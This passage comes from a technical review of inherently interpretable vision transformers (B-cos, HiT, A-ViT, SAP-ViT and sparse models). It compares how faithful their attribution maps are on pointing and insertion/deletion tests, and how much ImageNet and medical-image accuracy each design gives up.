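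To test the explanations, they combined four images of different classes into one and measured how much of the positive credit for each class fell on that class's image. The models' own maps did 2.47 times as well as rollout, the best of the other methods applied to the same models, though rollout gives the same map for every class and so can't do better than chance on this test. The second test removed up to a quarter of the pixels in order of importance, using the 250 images that each model classified correctly with the most confidence. The models' own maps did 1.99 times as well as rollout on this test.

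In *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained complete vision transformers on ImageNet. On the test with four images, the base model's own maps put 74.6 percent of the positive credit in the right place, compared with 25 percent for rollout and about 55 percent for integrated gradients. Adding four convolutional layers before the transformer raised the score of the model's own maps to 86.5 percent. Böhle and colleagues suggest that the richer starting vectors keep the first attention layers from mixing patches that look alike but belong to different objects.

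Their maps are not quite complete because these models add position embeddings to the patches, and the embeddings affect the score but belong to no pixel. They report that adding the embeddings did not harm the explanations. The earlier paper avoided the problem by giving each head a learned table of preferences between positions and multiplying the head's attention weights by the values in that table. This also made the B-cos models more accurate than position embeddings did.

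### Comparing the cost in accuracy

The loss in accuracy depends on which ordinary model is used for comparison. The table shows ImageNet accuracy in percent. A-ViT, a model designed for speed, drops patches as it runs, and the patches it keeps longest serve as its explanation.

| Model | Do patches mix? | Accuracy | Ordinary model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiT-B without pooling | No | 71.5 | 81.1 | −9.6 |
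| HiT-B | Only within pooled squares | 75.0 | 81.1 | −6.1 |
| B-cos ViT-B | Yes | 74.4 | 75.3 | −0.9 |
| B-cos ViT-B with convolutions | Yes | 77.1 | 76.8 | +0.3 |
| A-ViT-S | Yes | 78.6 | 79.8 | −1.2 |

HiT-B and the plain B-cos model are about equally accurate, but HiT-B trained for 600 epochs and the B-cos model for only 90. The B-cos models and their ordinary counterparts were trained the same way, so the difference of 0.9 points is a cleaner estimate of the accuracy lost to the design than the 6.1 for HiT-B. B-cos lowers accuracy more in smaller models, by 5.2 points in the small version and 10.3 in the smallest.

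Without pooling, the Hindered Transformer's performance drops by close to the nine points that Murphy's small classifier lost when it ran without attention between patches. Together with the large gain from convolutional pooling, this suggests that most of the drop comes from stopping patches from exchanging information. Having fewer heads can't be the cause, since HiT-B has as many as the models it is compared with.

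In return, the Hindered Transformer seems to give more faithful maps. Jeanneret and colleagues compared it with B-cos and A-ViT on ImageNet, using their rescaled insertion and deletion curves, and HiT-B did best. They also object that B-cos transformers rely on convolutional layers at the start, but only some versions do, and the B-cos model in their own accuracy table does not.

### Adding up the last layer only

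A simpler option is to leave the transformer alone and change only the classifier. *SAP-ViT* gives each final patch vector $e_i$ a weight $\alpha_i$, with the weights summing to 1, and applies a linear classifier to the weighted sum instead of the final CLS vector. Position $i$ then contributes $\alpha_i\, w \cdot e_i$ to the class score. Training also penalises spread-out weights, so that a few positions supply most of the evidence.

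On four sets of medical images, this model was more accurate than an ordinary vision transformer with the same configuration. The difference ranged from 2.0 percentage points on brain scans (99.3 against 97.3 percent) to 9.8 on breast ultrasound (87.8 against 78.0). But the ultrasound set has only 780 images, and the ordinary model's accuracy on it varied by several points between runs.

The sum is exact, but it adds contributions from positions whose vectors have already mixed with one another. To trace these contributions back to the image, *SAP-ViT* trains a second network to estimate the information each influential position received from other positions, then compares this estimate with every input patch. The paper describes the result as approximate.

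A more specific reason for doubt is that one part of the training rewards the estimate for resembling the patch at the same position, although the estimate is supposed to capture information from other patches. If the ear position had gathered information from the sand, this reward would push the map towards the ear and patches that look like it. The second network also never uses the attention weights, which record where the information came from. And it chooses the influential positions by their weights $\alpha_i$ alone, so the map is the same for every class.

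The difference between insertion and deletion averaged 0.216 for *SAP-ViT* and 0.143 for LIME, the best of the other methods. LIME fits a simple model to the effects of hiding image regions. But on chest X-rays with pneumonia, *SAP-ViT* scored 0.130 and LIME 0.248. The paper suggests that the evidence for pneumonia is spread over more of the image than a few positions can represent. LIME and most of the other methods were applied to the ordinary model, so differences in confidence between that model and *SAP-ViT* may affect the comparison.

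### Sparse attention and sparse weights

Sparse attention limits mixing between tokens without eliminating it. Draye and colleagues penalised attention connections while training the single-head model to add two-digit numbers. They found that the resulting attention pattern was simple enough to follow and that the model still got the sum right.

In their sparse version of GPT-2, a head attends to far fewer than one token per position on average, so most of the time it moves no information. Prediction error rose only slightly, but an image classifier that has to combine evidence from many patches might lose more accuracy.

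Removing a vision transformer's parameters seems to help much less than removing its attention connections. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) used 2,000 images to measure how far attribution maps beat random ones on the insertion test. The advantage was 0.20 for the original model. It was 0.05 higher with 70 percent of the weights removed and 0.03 higher with 90 percent removed, after the pruned models had recovered through distillation (learning to imitate another model's outputs). Fine-tuning the original model without removing anything raised the advantage to 0.32. When the paper divided each insertion score by the model's confidence in the intact image, the pruned models did worse than the original.
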